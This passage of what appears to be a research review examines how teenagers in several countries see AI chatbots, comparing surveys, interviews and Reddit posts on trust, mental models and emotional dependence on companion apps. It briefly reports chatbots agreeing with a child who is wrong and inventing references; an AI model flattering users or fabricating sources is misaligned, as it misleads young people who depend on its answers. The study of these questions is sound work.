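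The measure of checking is weak because it relies on what teenagers say they do, and most of them know which answer a teacher would like. Brazilian participants also chose "often" or "almost always" more than the others for most activities. If they use the top of a scale more freely, their six-point lead over the Americans in checking may mean nothing. The gap between France and the other two countries is harder to dismiss. Teenagers who check often may still rely on chatbots inappropriately. Brazilians reported more checking than Americans, but they were also the most likely to have a chatbot complete an entire school assignment: 46% did so frequently, compared with about a third of American and a quarter of French teenagers.

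These results don't show how individual teenagers think, because national averages can follow one pattern while individuals within every country follow the opposite one. The table below gives an example. The second and last columns are the survey's results, treated for simplicity as if everyone had rated a chatbot, and the two columns between them are invented.

| | See their chatbot as human-like | Of these, check often (invented) | Of the rest, check often (invented) | All who check often |
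|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 54% | 45% | 56% | 50% |
| US | 40% | 38% | 48% | 44% |
| France | 37% | 18% | 31% | 26% |

In this imaginary case, teenagers who find their chatbot human-like check less in all three countries, as the simple rule predicts. Brazil still has the highest overall rate of checking because Brazilians in both groups check more, perhaps because of their schools. One could as easily invent figures with the same national totals in which teenagers who find their chatbot human-like check more in every country.

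To find out, someone would have to compare the two groups within each country, among teenagers of the same age who use chatbots equally often and have had similar teaching. The lab has the data for this comparison but did not include it in its report. The report also omits the responses to another questionnaire statement, "[AI chatbot] cares about my feelings", which is closer than "human-like" to the belief that worries parents.

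What Bickham and colleagues do compare within each country is daily and less frequent users. Daily users are more likely to feel that they need to consult a chatbot before making decisions:

| | Daily users | Less frequent users |
|---|---|---|
| US | 49% | 18% |
| Brazil | 53% | 30% |
| France | 33% | 18% |

Daily users are also more likely to find a chatbot easier to talk to than a real person (65% against 36% in the US), and American daily users are far more likely to say that they have a close relationship with it (49% against 17%). Teenagers who use chatbots often evidently also tend to see them in personal terms and feel that they need their advice. But these groups are defined by use rather than belief, and the researchers do not say which group checks the chatbot's answers more.

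Bickham and colleagues suggest that use becomes more personal as teenagers gain experience, but the Brazilian results don't fit that idea well either. Nearly half of the Americans had used chatbots for at least a year, whereas many of the Brazilians had begun within the past six months, yet the Brazilians more often think a chatbot can be a friend. National attitudes may matter more than experience, and teenagers may have picked up their view of chatbots at home. Bickham and colleagues cite figures from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, in which about 70% of Brazilian adults thought that technology had improved social connections, compared with about 25% of French adults.

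### The belief that chatbots do not judge

Three quarters of the American raters and four fifths of the French called their chatbot non-judgmental, but only 47% of the Brazilians did. Bickham and colleagues think this quality could explain why some teenagers go to chatbots for personal advice or to express their feelings. That is a reasonable guess about individuals, but the differences between countries don't support it. 34% of Brazilian teenagers frequently express their thoughts and feelings to a chatbot, compared with 13% of French teenagers. The low Brazilian rating also seems odd because 80% of the Brazilian raters called their chatbot warm. "Judgmental" may not have translated neatly into Portuguese, and some teenagers may have taken it as praise for good judgement.

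A teenager can also believe that a chatbot doesn't judge them but not care much about that. In the survey of AI companion use in *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (Robb and Mann, 2025), users could choose up to three reasons for using companions. Only 14% chose "They don't judge me", and 12% chose being able to say things they wouldn't tell friends or family. Entertainment (30%) and curiosity about the technology (28%) were far more common.

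The belief looks more important when the question is about speaking freely. In October 2026 the Knight Foundation, an American funder of journalism and the arts, published *Young People and the Future of Free Expression* (2026), a study with the polling company Ipsos of how free young people feel to say what they think. *Young people trust AI more than the people in their lives* (Werdmuller, 2026), a blog post about the study, reports that 48% of chatbot users of high-school age felt freer to speak to chatbots than to the people in their lives. Young people from low-income backgrounds felt this more than most. According to the post, respondents held back with other people because they feared judgement and conflict.

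His headline turns "freer to speak" into "trust", which is different. A boy might tell ChatGPT about a crush because it can't repeat the secret at school, and still think its advice about girls is useless. Bay (2026), in *When AI Becomes a Student's Confidant*, reports research by the Rithm Project, an American group, suggesting that young people don't have to trust AI to turn to it for advice, as long as confiding in it seems less risky than confiding in a person. Speaking freely also doesn't mean feeling better understood, which only 11% of AI users reported in the 2026 Common Sense Media census. If the Rithm Project is right, lessons about chatbots' errors might make teenagers doubt the advice but confide just as much.

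The belief that "it won't judge me" is largely true of social risk, because a chatbot isn't a classmate who might think less of a teenager afterwards. It is less reassuring about privacy because, as Werdmuller points out, the company may keep and use the conversation. The belief can also mislead teenagers about the advice they get. *Me, myself and AI* (2025), a study by the British online-safety charity Internet Matters, warns that chatbots sometimes agree with a child who is wrong. A teenager who asks whether he treated a friend badly may need an answer that criticises him.

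### Accurate for three quarters, distrusted by half

The teenagers in Robb and Mann's survey seem at first far more sceptical than the lab's American raters. Half of the teenagers distrusted the information or advice of AI companions, while three quarters of the raters, half a year later, called their own chatbot accurate. NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, conducted Robb and Mann's survey for Common Sense Media between 30 April and 14 May 2025. It questioned 1,060 Americans aged 13 to 17, of whom 719 came from a panel of randomly chosen households and 341 from a panel of volunteers. NORC gives a margin of error of 4.2 points.

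Little of that gap may be due to teenagers changing their minds. Robb and Mann counted teenagers who trusted companions "a little" as distrusting them, along with those who answered "not at all". Another 27% trusted them "somewhat", and 23% "quite a bit" or "completely". They also asked everyone, including the 28% who had never used a companion. If all of those non-users distrusted companions, only about 30% of users did. The lab asked teenagers about a chatbot they had chosen to use every week, and people tend not to keep using a source they think is wrong. For many, that chatbot would have been a general one like ChatGPT.

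Among teenagers aged 13 and 14, 27% trusted AI companions' advice quite a bit or completely, compared with 20% of those aged 15 to 17. Common Sense Media's *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions* (2025), the press release for the survey, calls this an "AI literacy gap". Differences in knowledge of AI may explain it, but the survey did not test what teenagers knew. Older teenagers may also trust companions less because they have had more bad experiences with them or ask them harder questions.

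A third of users had at some time chosen to talk to a companion instead of a real person about something important or serious. Robb and Mann don't say how many of these teenagers were among the half who distrusted companions.

British children gave more trusting answers. In April and May 2025, Internet Matters surveyed a representative sample of 1,000 children aged 9 to 17, 64% of whom had used a chatbot. Among users, 51% were confident that a chatbot's advice is true. 40% had no concerns about following that advice, and another 36% were unsure whether they should have any. These children were younger on average than the Americans and were asked about chatbots in general, so the two countries may differ less than the numbers do.

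Internet Matters also held discussion groups with 27 regular users aged 13 to 17. A 14-year-old boy said that chatbots sometimes get things wrong, "but it doesn't change how I interact with it too much". In a survey, he would count as someone who knows about errors, but that knowledge seems to have little effect on how he uses chatbots. Perhaps he asks only about things that don't matter much.

### What counts as a friend, and what counts as a companion

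Robb and Mann asked teenagers how they "use or view" AI companions and let them pick several answers. Forty-six percent chose "as a tool or program", and 9% chose "as a friend or best friend". Robb and Mann call the 46% a majority. It is less than half of all teenagers, but could be as much as 64% of those who had used a companion. The question also mixes beliefs with uses. A girl who talks to a chatbot about her anxiety and thinks of it as a program could truthfully tick both "emotional or mental health support" and "tool".

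Other ways of asking about friendship give anything from 6% to 38%.

| Survey | What the young people said | Who answered | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bickham and colleagues, US | Chatbots "can serve as a friend" | Chatbot users, 13–17 | 38% |
| Internet Matters, UK | Talking to a chatbot "is like talking to a friend" | Chatbot users, 9–17 | 35% |
| Robb and Mann, US | They use or view companions "as a friend or best friend" | All teenagers, 13–17 | 9% |
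| Internet Matters, UK | They had chatted with one because "I wanted a friend" | Chatbot users, 9–17 | 6% |

The two British figures come from the same survey, so neither country nor year can explain the difference. A child can find that a chatbot talks like a friend without having gone to it for friendship. Likewise, a teenager with plenty of friends can agree that a chatbot "can serve as a friend", because the statement is about what is possible, perhaps for somebody lonelier. The low figures are better evidence of what young people want from chatbots, although some may be reluctant to admit wanting a friend.

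The averages also obscure the answers of vulnerable children, for whom this matters most. Internet Matters classed children as vulnerable if they received support for special educational needs or had a physical or mental health condition that required professional help. Among chatbot users, 16% of vulnerable children had wanted a friend, compared with 4% of others, and 23% used chatbots because they had nobody else to speak to, compared with 9%. The percentages are rough because there were only about 133 vulnerable users, but a fourfold difference is unlikely to be due to chance. A child with no one else to talk to may still know that a chatbot is a program. Another 14-year-old boy in the discussion groups, who liked being able to socialise when his friends were offline, said that "not everything has to be exactly real".

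"Companion" is an even broader term than "friend". Robb and Mann's widely quoted finding is that 72% of American teenagers have used an AI companion at least once. They told the teenagers that companions are "like digital friends or characters", good for chatting about your day or anything on your mind, and that ChatGPT or Claude could count if used that way. They excluded homework helpers, but concede that some respondents may have counted ordinary use of ChatGPT. Because their definition practically suggested the answer "friend", it is more telling that so few teenagers chose it.

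The figures are far smaller when surveys count products instead of uses. In the Internet Matters survey, 8% of children had used Character.AI and 2% Replika. Figures based on purpose fall in between. Hopelab cites 12% of American teenagers using chatbots for emotional support or advice in the Pew survey, and 18% using AI for personal and relational support in a Rithm Project survey. The Digital Wellness Lab defined companions more narrowly still, as chatbots with distinct personalities that simulate conversation with another person. Robb and Mann would count a teenager who tells ChatGPT about a bad day at school as a companion user, but the lab probably would not.

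## Interviews and classroom studies: how teenagers explain chatbots

A survey can record whether teenagers call a chatbot accurate or warm, but it rarely shows what they think is happening when the chatbot answers them. To learn that, researchers have to talk to teenagers or watch them work through a problem. Qiu and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai surveyed Chinese secondary-school students to test whether four traits predicted trust in chatbots, then asked some of them to explain their answers.

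### Four predictions about trust

The researchers sent 213 questionnaires to students at one junior high school and two high schools. They discarded 61 because the students had never used a chatbot, failed an attention check or answered in a suspicious pattern. That left 152, one fewer than the number in the paper's introduction. The average age was just under 16, and 97 of the students were girls.

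The researchers measured trust with 12 statements, each rated from 1 to 5. The statements covered competence, the user's interest, risk ("there could be negative consequences when using chatbots") and whether a user could depend on a chatbot "completely". The researchers reversed the scores of negative statements and added up the ratings, so totals could range from 12 to 60.

| Trait | Why the researchers expected it to matter | Expected link with trust | Correlation found | Probability of a link this strong by chance alone |
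|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI literacy, self-rated | Knowledge gives an accurate idea of what chatbots can do | Positive | 0.10 | 22% |
| Ego identity, a settled sense of who one is | Secure teenagers judge a new technology with more confidence | Positive | 0.13 | 11% |
| Social anxiety | Anxious teenagers want predictability, and chatbots are unpredictable | Negative | −0.035 | 67% |
| Resilience, the ability to recover from setbacks | Resilient teenagers use technology more deliberately | Positive | 0.183 | Under 5% |

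Of the four traits, only resilience had a statistically significant correlation with trust at the usual 5% threshold, and it accounts for about 3% of the variation in trust. Even that result is shaky, because if none of the traits were linked to trust, four independent tests would still produce at least one significant result about 19% of the time. The correlations for resilience and identity are also too similar to conclude that one trait matters and the other doesn't.

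Those traits may still be relevant even though the three predictions failed, because a study of 152 students would miss a true correlation of 0.15 more than half the time. The prediction about literacy was odd, because someone who understands chatbots should trust them more for some requests and less for others, and these differences could cancel out in a total score. The literacy questionnaire also covered more than knowledge, with statements like "Artificial intelligence is closely related to my daily life".

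After finding such weak correlations, Qiu and colleagues looked at sex and age. Boys scored 39.1 on trust and girls 34.5. Sex accounted for about 9% of the variation in trust, more than any of the four traits. Among older students, the more anxious ones trusted chatbots less. Qiu and colleagues say this effect starts at age 16.52 and connect it with the pressure of the gaokao, China's university entrance examination. But 16.52 is only the age at which their statistical test could rule out an effect of zero, and a larger sample would probably have given a different age.

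The students' average total on the trust scale was 36.2, almost exactly the midpoint of 36, though the researchers describe their trust as relatively high. Many students may have thought chatbots were capable but risky, which would produce a total near the midpoint.

### A tool that always answers

Qiu and colleagues then interviewed 15 of the students, aged 16 to 19, 12 of them girls. Most used chatbots for schoolwork, such as debugging code or collecting material for an essay, and trusted them because the chatbots seemed quicker and more capable than the students themselves. One 16-year-old, who had used chatbots for less than a month, said she would believe the chatbot if it chose D on a question where she was unsure and had picked B: "I'll definitely believe it."

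Among more experienced users, 14 of the 15 described bad answers from chatbots, including invented references and garbled accounts of Chinese literature, but few gave up on the tool. They rephrased the question, opened a new chat or stopped asking about that subject. Many blamed their own way of asking. A student who does that can go on believing that the chatbot has the right answer and that better wording will produce it, which is a mistake when the chatbot has invented a reference.

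Few of them talked to a chatbot about serious emotional problems. One boy found chatbots too compliant, because "conflict is a crucial part of emotional experience". A 19-year-old who had confided in one about problems with other people found its replies formulaic. The 16-year-old who would accept option D kept her feelings to herself because she had seen videos about robots defeating humans and worried that an AI that knew her well might come to influence her emotions.

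When the interviewers asked how chatbots work, students who had claimed a fair understanding could only list things a chatbot does, such as "it can chat". Qiu and colleagues suspect that this overconfidence hid a link between literacy and trust. It could have done so only if some students overrated themselves more than others, because adding the same amount to every student's score would not change the correlation.

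The setting probably explains much of the emphasis on schoolwork. The Shanghai students were preparing for competitive examinations, and their teachers and parents encouraged them to study with AI but gave them almost no guidance on personal use. Some also had strict limits on screen time. The researchers recruited through schools and parents, which may have discouraged students from describing private use. *What kids tell chatbots but not you*, Etzioni's column for the technology site GeekWire, cites research by RAND, an American policy institute, in which 63% of people aged 12 to 21 who had asked a chatbot for help when sad, angry or nervous had told nobody. A small group of volunteers may therefore rarely mention emotional use even if it is common, and interviews in Shanghai can't show how teenagers elsewhere use chatbots.

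### Where teenagers think the answers come from

Other researchers have asked participants more directly where a chatbot's answers come from and whether it thinks, knows or feels. Most of these participants were younger than the Shanghai students. The participants' explanations fall into roughly six mental models, and each leads a user to expect different things from a chatbot.

| The chatbot is like | It gets its answers by | So a user expects |
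|---|---|---|
| A search engine | Looking them up online | Current information with a real page behind it |
| A database | Retrieving stored facts | The correct fact, or no answer if the fact is missing |
| A calculator | Following rules that people programmed | Sums and other exact tasks to come out right |
| A brain | Being intelligent | Good answers to anything hard, and an understanding of what was meant |
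| A person | Thinking and wanting things | Sincerity, so that an error looks like a lie and warmth looks like affection |
| A text predictor | Producing likely text from learned patterns | Fluent mistakes, imitation and perhaps nothing original |

Young people compared chatbots to search engines in the earliest studies. For *Testing, Socializing, Exploring*, Belghith, Mahdavi Goloujeh and colleagues (2024) watched 24 American children aged 10 to 14 try ChatGPT in small groups at a science museum in April 2023, about five months after its release. One girl said it was "like Google but it talks to you in first person". Others thought it searched the web or was connected to Google. The researchers classed every statement the children made about how ChatGPT works as a misconception, though some of their coding was strict and counted even the remark "it types so fast".

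The chatbot version in the museum had no web access, so the children were wrong to think it searched the web. They would often be right today, so a lesson that corrected them in 2023 would soon have gone out of date. Children can also make the opposite mistake. Dangol, Wolfe and colleagues talked with eight children about AI and puzzles for *Children's Mental Models of AI Reasoning* (2025). One boy insisted that "AI don't Google", and a girl agreed that it couldn't.

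Comparing a chatbot to a search engine can mislead even when the chatbot does search, because it writes the answer itself and may add things that none of the pages contain. Students don't always seem to consider this. In *Investigating Conversational Agents to Support Secondary School Students Learning CSP*, a 2026 study (CSP is an American computing course), one student liked knowing that "whatever I was searching for would have an answer". Only one student commented that ChatGPT had made something up, though the others may have known that it could and not mentioned it.

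Thinking of a chatbot as a database leads to even more confidence in it, because a database either holds a record or doesn't, so a user would have no reason to expect an invented one. The clearest evidence that people think this way comes from adults, in this case trainee teachers who will be explaining chatbots to teenagers. *Impact of Criterion-Based Reflection on Prospective Physics Teachers' Perceptions of ChatGPT-Generated Content* (2024) found that this was their most common idea of ChatGPT. One trainee said "It's just a database", and none described a language model in detail.

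Some teenagers are as confident in chatbots as they could reasonably be in a database. According to *Artificial Intelligence in Secondary Education* (2026), 42 of 45 Greek upper-secondary students believed before a lesson that GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model from 2024, never made errors. Afterwards they were considerably worried about whether they could trust it. Nearly all the Shanghai interviewees had seen a chatbot get something wrong, so they are unlikely to have believed it never made errors. The Greek result doesn't show how the students thought GPT-4o worked, because they could have considered it infallible whether they pictured a database, a search engine or a brain.

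People can also combine several ideas of how a system works, even if those ideas conflict. Solyst, Yang and colleagues (2024) call this a pastiche model in *Children's Overtrust and Shifting Perspectives of Generative AI*. They held workshops where 26 American middle-school girls judged screenshots of ChatGPT's answers. Many of the girls compared ChatGPT to Google or "an advanced Alexa" and reasoned correctly that it was limited by the data available to it, but they also expected it to be as good at arithmetic as a calculator. One found it "very shocking" that it got a long multiplication wrong. After seeing the errors, the girls shifted from too much trust towards disillusionment. Current chatbots are much better at multiplication, so the same demonstration would probably not work today.

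The idea of a brain seems to be more common among younger children. In their main study, Dangol and colleagues had 106 children in grades 3 to 8 (about 8 to 14 years old) solve visual puzzles from ARC, a test that researchers use to compare AI systems, and then write down whether and how AI could solve them. About a third gave explanations that amounted to AI being naturally clever, for example because it is fast or because "they are really smart". Slightly more (36%) thought AI learned patterns from examples, and others thought it followed rules that people had programmed. The belief that AI is naturally clever became rarer with age and disappeared by grade 7, but only about 21 of the children were in grades 7 and 8, so it may have been uncommon at that age rather than absent. The children were also explaining how AI solves puzzles, and they might explain its advice about a friend differently.

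### Whether it thinks, lies or feels

The children at the museum also described ChatGPT as a person. When it left two books off a list, a girl said "they forgot" and called it a "liar". A boy said, "He's smart". In *Understanding Teacher Perspectives and Experiences after Deployment of AI Literacy Curriculum* (2023), teachers described middle-school students debating whether chatbots were conscious. Some students thought consciousness required independent thought or even breathing. Others thought AI could learn over time without being conscious in the way humans are.

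It is hard to tell how literally to take such language, since adults also call their cars stubborn without meaning it literally. Teenagers on Reddit are often clearly half joking. Zhu (2026), in *AI Is Turning Too Human*, used a language model to sort 11,083 posts about AI from the subreddit r/teenagers, written between January 2023 and July 2026. One poster said that ChatGPT "got mad at me" and wondered whether AIs were becoming conscious. Another was annoyed that it had replied "Same", "like it's a person bro".

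The odds that a post about AI was mainly about its humanlike qualities fell by about 25% a year, and the odds that it was mainly about companionship fell by 13%. This fits Heyselaar's suggestion that people stop treating a technology socially as it becomes familiar. But it could also mean that teenagers no longer find a humanlike chatbot worth posting about. The people posting are anonymous, so some may not be teenagers.

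ChatGPT kept telling the museum children that it was an AI language model without feelings or a gender, but this did little to help them understand what it was. One girl called the disclaimer "overused". Another began calling ChatGPT an AI model, then admitted "I don't know what it is".

In *Detecting AI Impostors* (2026), middle-school students tried to identify AI agents during a live group activity. One student noticed that some of the agents said "hey fam", which the student hadn't heard from anyone in about three years, and suggested that "Maybe someone said it once and the AI assumed everyone says it". This explanation, the best from a child in these studies, comes close to describing how a model learns from text. It also explains how a chatbot can sound natural and still be wrong about the world.

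Even this mental model can mislead users if they take it to mean that AI only copies. ARC puzzles are designed so that memorised examples don't help, yet OpenAI's o3 model scored 87.5% on them in December 2024. Dangol and colleagues explain that developers train reasoning models like o3 on text and also reward them for solving problems. A teenager who thinks AI can only imitate may turn down good help with a new kind of problem.

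Few teenagers learn the predictor model from a teacher. Researchers at Texas Christian University surveyed 43 students entering grades 6 to 9, and more than half had taught themselves to use AI tools, while about a quarter had learned from a teacher (Education Week, 2025). When researchers supply the wording, children can seem to understand more than they do. In *Ask Me Anything* (2025), pupils, some of them first graders, chose from four explanations of a chatbot, and the most popular was "a smart computer program that learns from questions and answers". The interviewers in Shanghai gave students no list of explanations to choose from.

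### Homework and late-night conversations

One of the Shanghai interviewees objected when the researchers asked whether a chatbot "tries its best" to help her. She called the phrase "too anthropomorphic" and said it was better to talk about effectiveness. But she also said she trusted AI because there was "always someone—or something—that will respond when I need help". She seems to think of AI as a tool when she judges how well it works, but to see its constant availability as something more like company.

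This need not be a contradiction. Dangol and colleagues use "mental model" in the sense of the psychologist Philip Johnson-Laird, who held that people build such models on the spot to think about the situation they are in. A homework question usually has a right answer, so it is natural to compare the chatbot with other things that supply answers. A girl who tells a chatbot that her friends have stopped speaking to her wants a response to what she said rather than a fact, so she naturally compares it with a person who listens. She can switch between the two models without changing her mind about how the chatbot works.

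Knowing that a chatbot is a machine may even make it easier to confide in. A Black teenage girl told Hopelab that she asked chatbots questions about her body because it was "just me and a chatbot" and she felt no judgement. This knowledge also doesn't prevent social feelings. One Reddit poster in Zhu's study felt "praised, empathized, and genuinely... appreciated" by ChatGPT and Gemini before deciding that it was like "talking to a mirror". *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of heavy use of companion chatbots, describes a user who felt guilty about pursuing someone at school because it seemed to hurt the chatbot, "even though I knew it was not real".

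Some evidence suggests that young people want different things from chatbots used for different purposes. In *How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots*, 115 learners aged 8 to 18 built their own chatbots and set sliders from 1 to 3 for traits such as confidence and openness about limits. The 23 who built one chatbot for school and another for a hobby gave the school chatbot higher settings for openness about its limits (2.52 against 2.20) and formality (2.07 against 1.78). Nearly all of these 23 were probably aged 10 to 13, because few in the high-school group built more than one chatbot.

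Some of the middle-school students designed their hobby chatbots to be wrong. One student, who had built one of these and another that was not meant to be wrong, called both "pretty trustworthy, because they both do what they're meant to do". By that standard, a teenager could trust a chatbot to cheer her up while doubting what it says about history. The study doesn't show that teenagers do this, since the students were designing chatbots in a workshop, not turning to one for help. A direct test would observe the same teenagers when they seek comfort from a chatbot and when they ask it factual questions, and ask them each time how much they trust it.

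### What a single survey answer leaves out

If teenagers think of chatbots differently in different situations, a survey that asks for one answer will mostly record how they see chatbots in the situation that comes to mind first. Suppose a boy asks a chatbot 19 homework questions a week and, once a week, asks whether his life is worth all the effort. He can truthfully tick "tool", but that answer leaves out the conversation an adult would most want to know about.

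Qiu and colleagues think the students in their survey judged the trust statements with schoolwork in mind, so any effect of traits that matter in personal relationships, such as social anxiety, was unlikely to show up. They made this guess after seeing the results, but it is easy to test. Researchers could ask each student to respond to the same statements twice, once about homework and once about a personal problem, and see whether anxiety predicts only the second set of answers.

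Maheux, Boeldt and colleagues, in *How US Youth Use AI Chatbots*, analysed what 3,363 Americans aged 17 and under had typed into AI apps, and found that most used them to solve problems and find information. These young people had a parental monitoring app on their phones, which may have made some of them careful about what they typed. Their words are also a more reliable guide to the topic of a conversation than to how they saw the chatbot. *Adolescents & Anthropomorphic AI* (2026), a review of research, cites a survey by Internet Matters in which schoolwork and information were also the most common uses among British children. But in that survey, half of the vulnerable children who used chatbots said that talking to one was like talking to a friend.

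Short labels can also hide what a teenager means. Charles Ansevin, a 15-year-old from Ohio, is one of seven teenagers in NPR's *How do young people feel about AI?* (2026). He says ChatGPT is like a friend to him, but he describes having "intelligent discussions" with it, which may not be the kind of friendship that worries parents. Hazel, a 17-year-old New Yorker whom MIT Technology Review interviewed for its feature on 10- to 18-year-olds, won't use AI at all. According to Etzioni, her reason is the effect of data centres on local water supplies. A survey would count her as a non-user, and a question about trust or accuracy would miss her reason.

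Researchers could learn more about how beliefs relate to reliance by asking teenagers about particular occasions. They could ask what a teenager thought the chatbot was doing the last time they used one for homework, and whether they checked the answer. They could also ask what the teenager wanted from the chatbot the last time they told it about something that upset them, and whom else they told. The second pair of questions would need to be private, particularly from parents, and some teenagers would still not answer honestly. But the answers would link a belief to something the teenager did in the same situation, and a general question about whether chatbots are tools or friends can't provide that link.

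## Emotional dependence: teenagers' own accounts and studies that follow them over time

Some teenagers describe how they rely on a chatbot without being prompted by researchers, because they want help from strangers. Character.AI, a companion app where users talk with invented characters or create their own, has a Reddit forum with more than 2.5 million members. *Romance, Relief, and Regret* (Namvarpour, Brofsky and colleagues, 2025) presents an analysis of 318 posts there by users who appeared to be 13 to 17 and wrote about relying on the app too much. The researchers have revised the study since it came out in July 2025.

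The researchers collected posts from January 2023 to April 2025 that contained words such as "addict", "obsess" or "quit". Removing duplicates and deleted posts left 5,535. They then used GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, to select posts that, judging by the text, were very likely written by teenagers. It selected 497, and the researchers discarded 179 of these as irrelevant.

Nobody checked the posters' real ages. The first author judged 100 random posts by hand, and agreement with the model was 0.74, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Both judgments relied only on the text, so they could agree and still be wrong. The filter could include a 19-year-old posing as 16, and it would probably miss a 16-year-old who never mentioned school or age.

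The researchers described overreliance using six signs that psychologists use for behavioural addiction: the activity dominates a person's thoughts, changes their mood and conflicts with the rest of their life, and the person needs more and more of it, feels bad without it and goes back to it after quitting. They sorted reasons for starting and stopping into their own themes. The first author then coded all the posts alone, so we don't know whether a second reader would have sorted them the same way. The researchers also reworded the posts they quote.

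### From the first chat to trying to quit

A post could count towards several of these themes or none.

| Stage | What the teenager described | Posts (of 318) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting | Coping with stress or distress | 39 |
| | Loneliness or isolation | 24 |
| | Support with mental health | 13 |
| | Creative writing or role-play | 10 |
| | Boredom | 8 |
| Attachment | Strong bond with a character | 43 |
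| | A character in place of a missing or lost person | 25 |
| Conflict | Frustration at being unable to stop | 60 |
| | Putting the app before everything else | 40 |
| | Shame | 18 |
| Quitting | Realising that the app was doing harm | 40 |
| | Asking how to quit | 36 |
| | Quitting and going back | 15 |
| | Using it less after finding new company | 18 |
| | Leaving because of stricter content filters | 17 |

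One teenager used the app occasionally until "I started to sink into depression", then used it every day. Another made a character to serve as a father. Some fell in love with a character or stopped answering their friends. One spent breaks and lunch on the app and skipped classes for it. Another repeatedly deleted the app but reinstalled it whenever they felt low.

The researchers didn't follow anyone from one stage to the next, so the table doesn't show how a typical user's experience unfolds. Only 13 posts described use that began innocently and grew into something serious. The finding that most began for emotional reasons also comes from a minority of the posts. The counts of reasons for starting add up to 94, so the researchers recorded no reason for at least 224 posts.

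The numbers don't show how common any of this is among teenagers who use Character.AI, because the researchers found the posts by searching for words people use when they worry about a habit. Teenagers who happily use the app for an hour a week would rarely write such a post, and neither would those who are deeply attached to it but see nothing wrong with that. Attachment may not be a problem in itself. *The adaptive ecological trap*, a study of adolescents who depend on AI, distinguishes dependence from emotional attachment because a person can be attached to a chatbot without harm to their schoolwork or friendships.

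### "I understand it's not real"

Several of these teenagers knew they were talking to a machine. One was heartbroken when a character stopped showing care, "even though I understand it's not real". Another felt anxious when away from a character but felt bad while chatting "because they're fake". A third had given up drawing and writing and regretted putting effort into "a soulless bot".

In the revised version of their paper, Namvarpour and colleagues describe users in general as "acutely aware" that they were dealing with a machine. That may be too strong, because they didn't code posts for this awareness and so can't say how many posters expressed it. Some posts also suggest otherwise. In 22 posts, teenagers treated a chatbot as a companion or a real person. One wrote "We're both terrified", fearing that an update would delete a chatbot lover.

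Another teenager, who had deleted the app, still thought about the characters every day and felt guilty for having "abandoned" them. This poster may have known that the characters were software but suspected that they could be hurt. Or the guilt may have come without any such belief, just as people feel sad at a film without believing that its events are real.

Telling teenagers like these that they are talking to an AI would only repeat what they already know. A reminder during a conversation might still help, since the adults in Volpato and colleagues' study seemed to lose sight of this while chatting. But thinking about it can also hurt. One teenager who had sought out romantic partners, parents and best friends among the bots wrote that the fact it was "just AI" made them feel even more isolated. Reminding lonely people that the bot isn't real also reminds them that nobody is listening.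 According to the researchers, some teenagers did want to leave because the relationship felt artificial, but they found it hard to let go.

However, the posts don't show that it's useless to know a character is only a program. Teenagers who never became attached because they kept this in mind would have had nothing to post about, so the sample consists almost entirely of people for whom knowing was not enough. We can't tell from it how many others avoided attachment this way.

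When posters explained why they wanted to stop, they wrote more often about what they were losing by using the app than about what the app was. One realised they had spent a whole summer talking to AI and were no closer to a real romance. Another didn't want to look back on being 17 and remember mostly chats. These are beliefs about the teenagers' own lives, which they wouldn't get from understanding how chatbots work.

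Others used the app less because they no longer needed it for company, though their beliefs about the chatbot may not have changed. One stopped feeling the urge to use it after spending more time with friends, and another saw no reason to role-play with a bot after getting a boyfriend.

Namvarpour and colleagues therefore recommend that companies, besides being honest about the chatbot's nature, build natural stopping points into conversations and help users leave at their own pace. They also warn against cutting teenagers off suddenly, citing reports of distress among teenagers who lost their companions when Character.AI introduced strict age limits after the study ended. Some posters had already grieved over characters the company deleted. One called their own dependence "very unhealthy" but said the loss still hurt.

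### Surveys that compare beliefs with dependence

The Reddit posts come only from people with a problem, so they can't show whether people who hold a particular belief are more likely to develop the problem. To find out, researchers need to compare people who hold the belief with people who don't. Most surveys that have made this comparison didn't measure harmful reliance by teenagers.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Determinants of rural middle school students' adoption of AI chatbots*, asked 317 students in rural China about using a chatbot for their mental health. Students were more willing to use one if they thought of chatbots as more humanlike, expected it to be useful and easy to use, or thought people around them approved. They were less willing if they saw more risk, for instance to their privacy. How much they expected to enjoy it made no difference.

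The study measured whether students said they intended to use a chatbot, not their actual use. Many had little experience of AI, so they may have been rating an imagined chatbot. Intending to use one also isn't a sign of overreliance. Many rural Chinese schools have no trained mental-health teacher, and more than half of rural students board, often with their parents working far away. For a student with nobody qualified to talk to, trying a well-designed chatbot could be sensible.

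In *Perceived AI empowerment and threat in relation to university students' dependence*, Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026) surveyed 360 Chinese university students in April and May 2026 and found that trust in AI was linked with dependence on it. About half of the students were in their first year, so many were close in age to older teenagers. Those who felt that AI made them more capable tended to trust it more and to report more dependence on it. Those who worried that it threatened their learning, privacy or future tended to report less trust and less dependence.

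Zhu and colleagues relied on students' own reports of dependence, and asked about handing over academic work rather than emotional attachment. They did not observe whether the more trusting students accepted more wrong answers. They also measured trust and dependence at the same time, so they can't tell whether trust led to dependence. Dependence could also lead to trust, since a student who can no longer write an essay without AI has a good reason to persuade herself that it is trustworthy. The researchers discarded 379 of the 739 questionnaires they received, for reasons such as completion in under a minute, which suggests that many respondents weren't taking the survey seriously.

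Only one of these surveys directly compares a belief with loneliness, and its participants were adults. In *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence*, Liu, Shih and colleagues (2026) surveyed 666 Chinese users of AI companions, recruited through online fan communities. Seeing the companion as humanlike correlated with emotional dependence at 0.56, compared with 0.19 for loneliness. In a model that included both, along with how far the conversations met users' psychological needs, the link between seeing the companion as humanlike and dependence was still 0.385. The link between loneliness and dependence fell to 0.016, which was not statistically significant.

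This is weaker evidence than it first seems that the belief matters and the need doesn't, because the two questionnaires overlap. One of the six statements about human-likeness was that the companion's emotional expressions "make me feel that it truly cares about me", and others were about how well it understands the user. One of the six statements about dependence was "I feel that my AI companion really understands me as a person". People who agree with the human-likeness statements will tend to agree with this one too, whatever their habits. The Common Sense census's measure of dependence has the same flaw.

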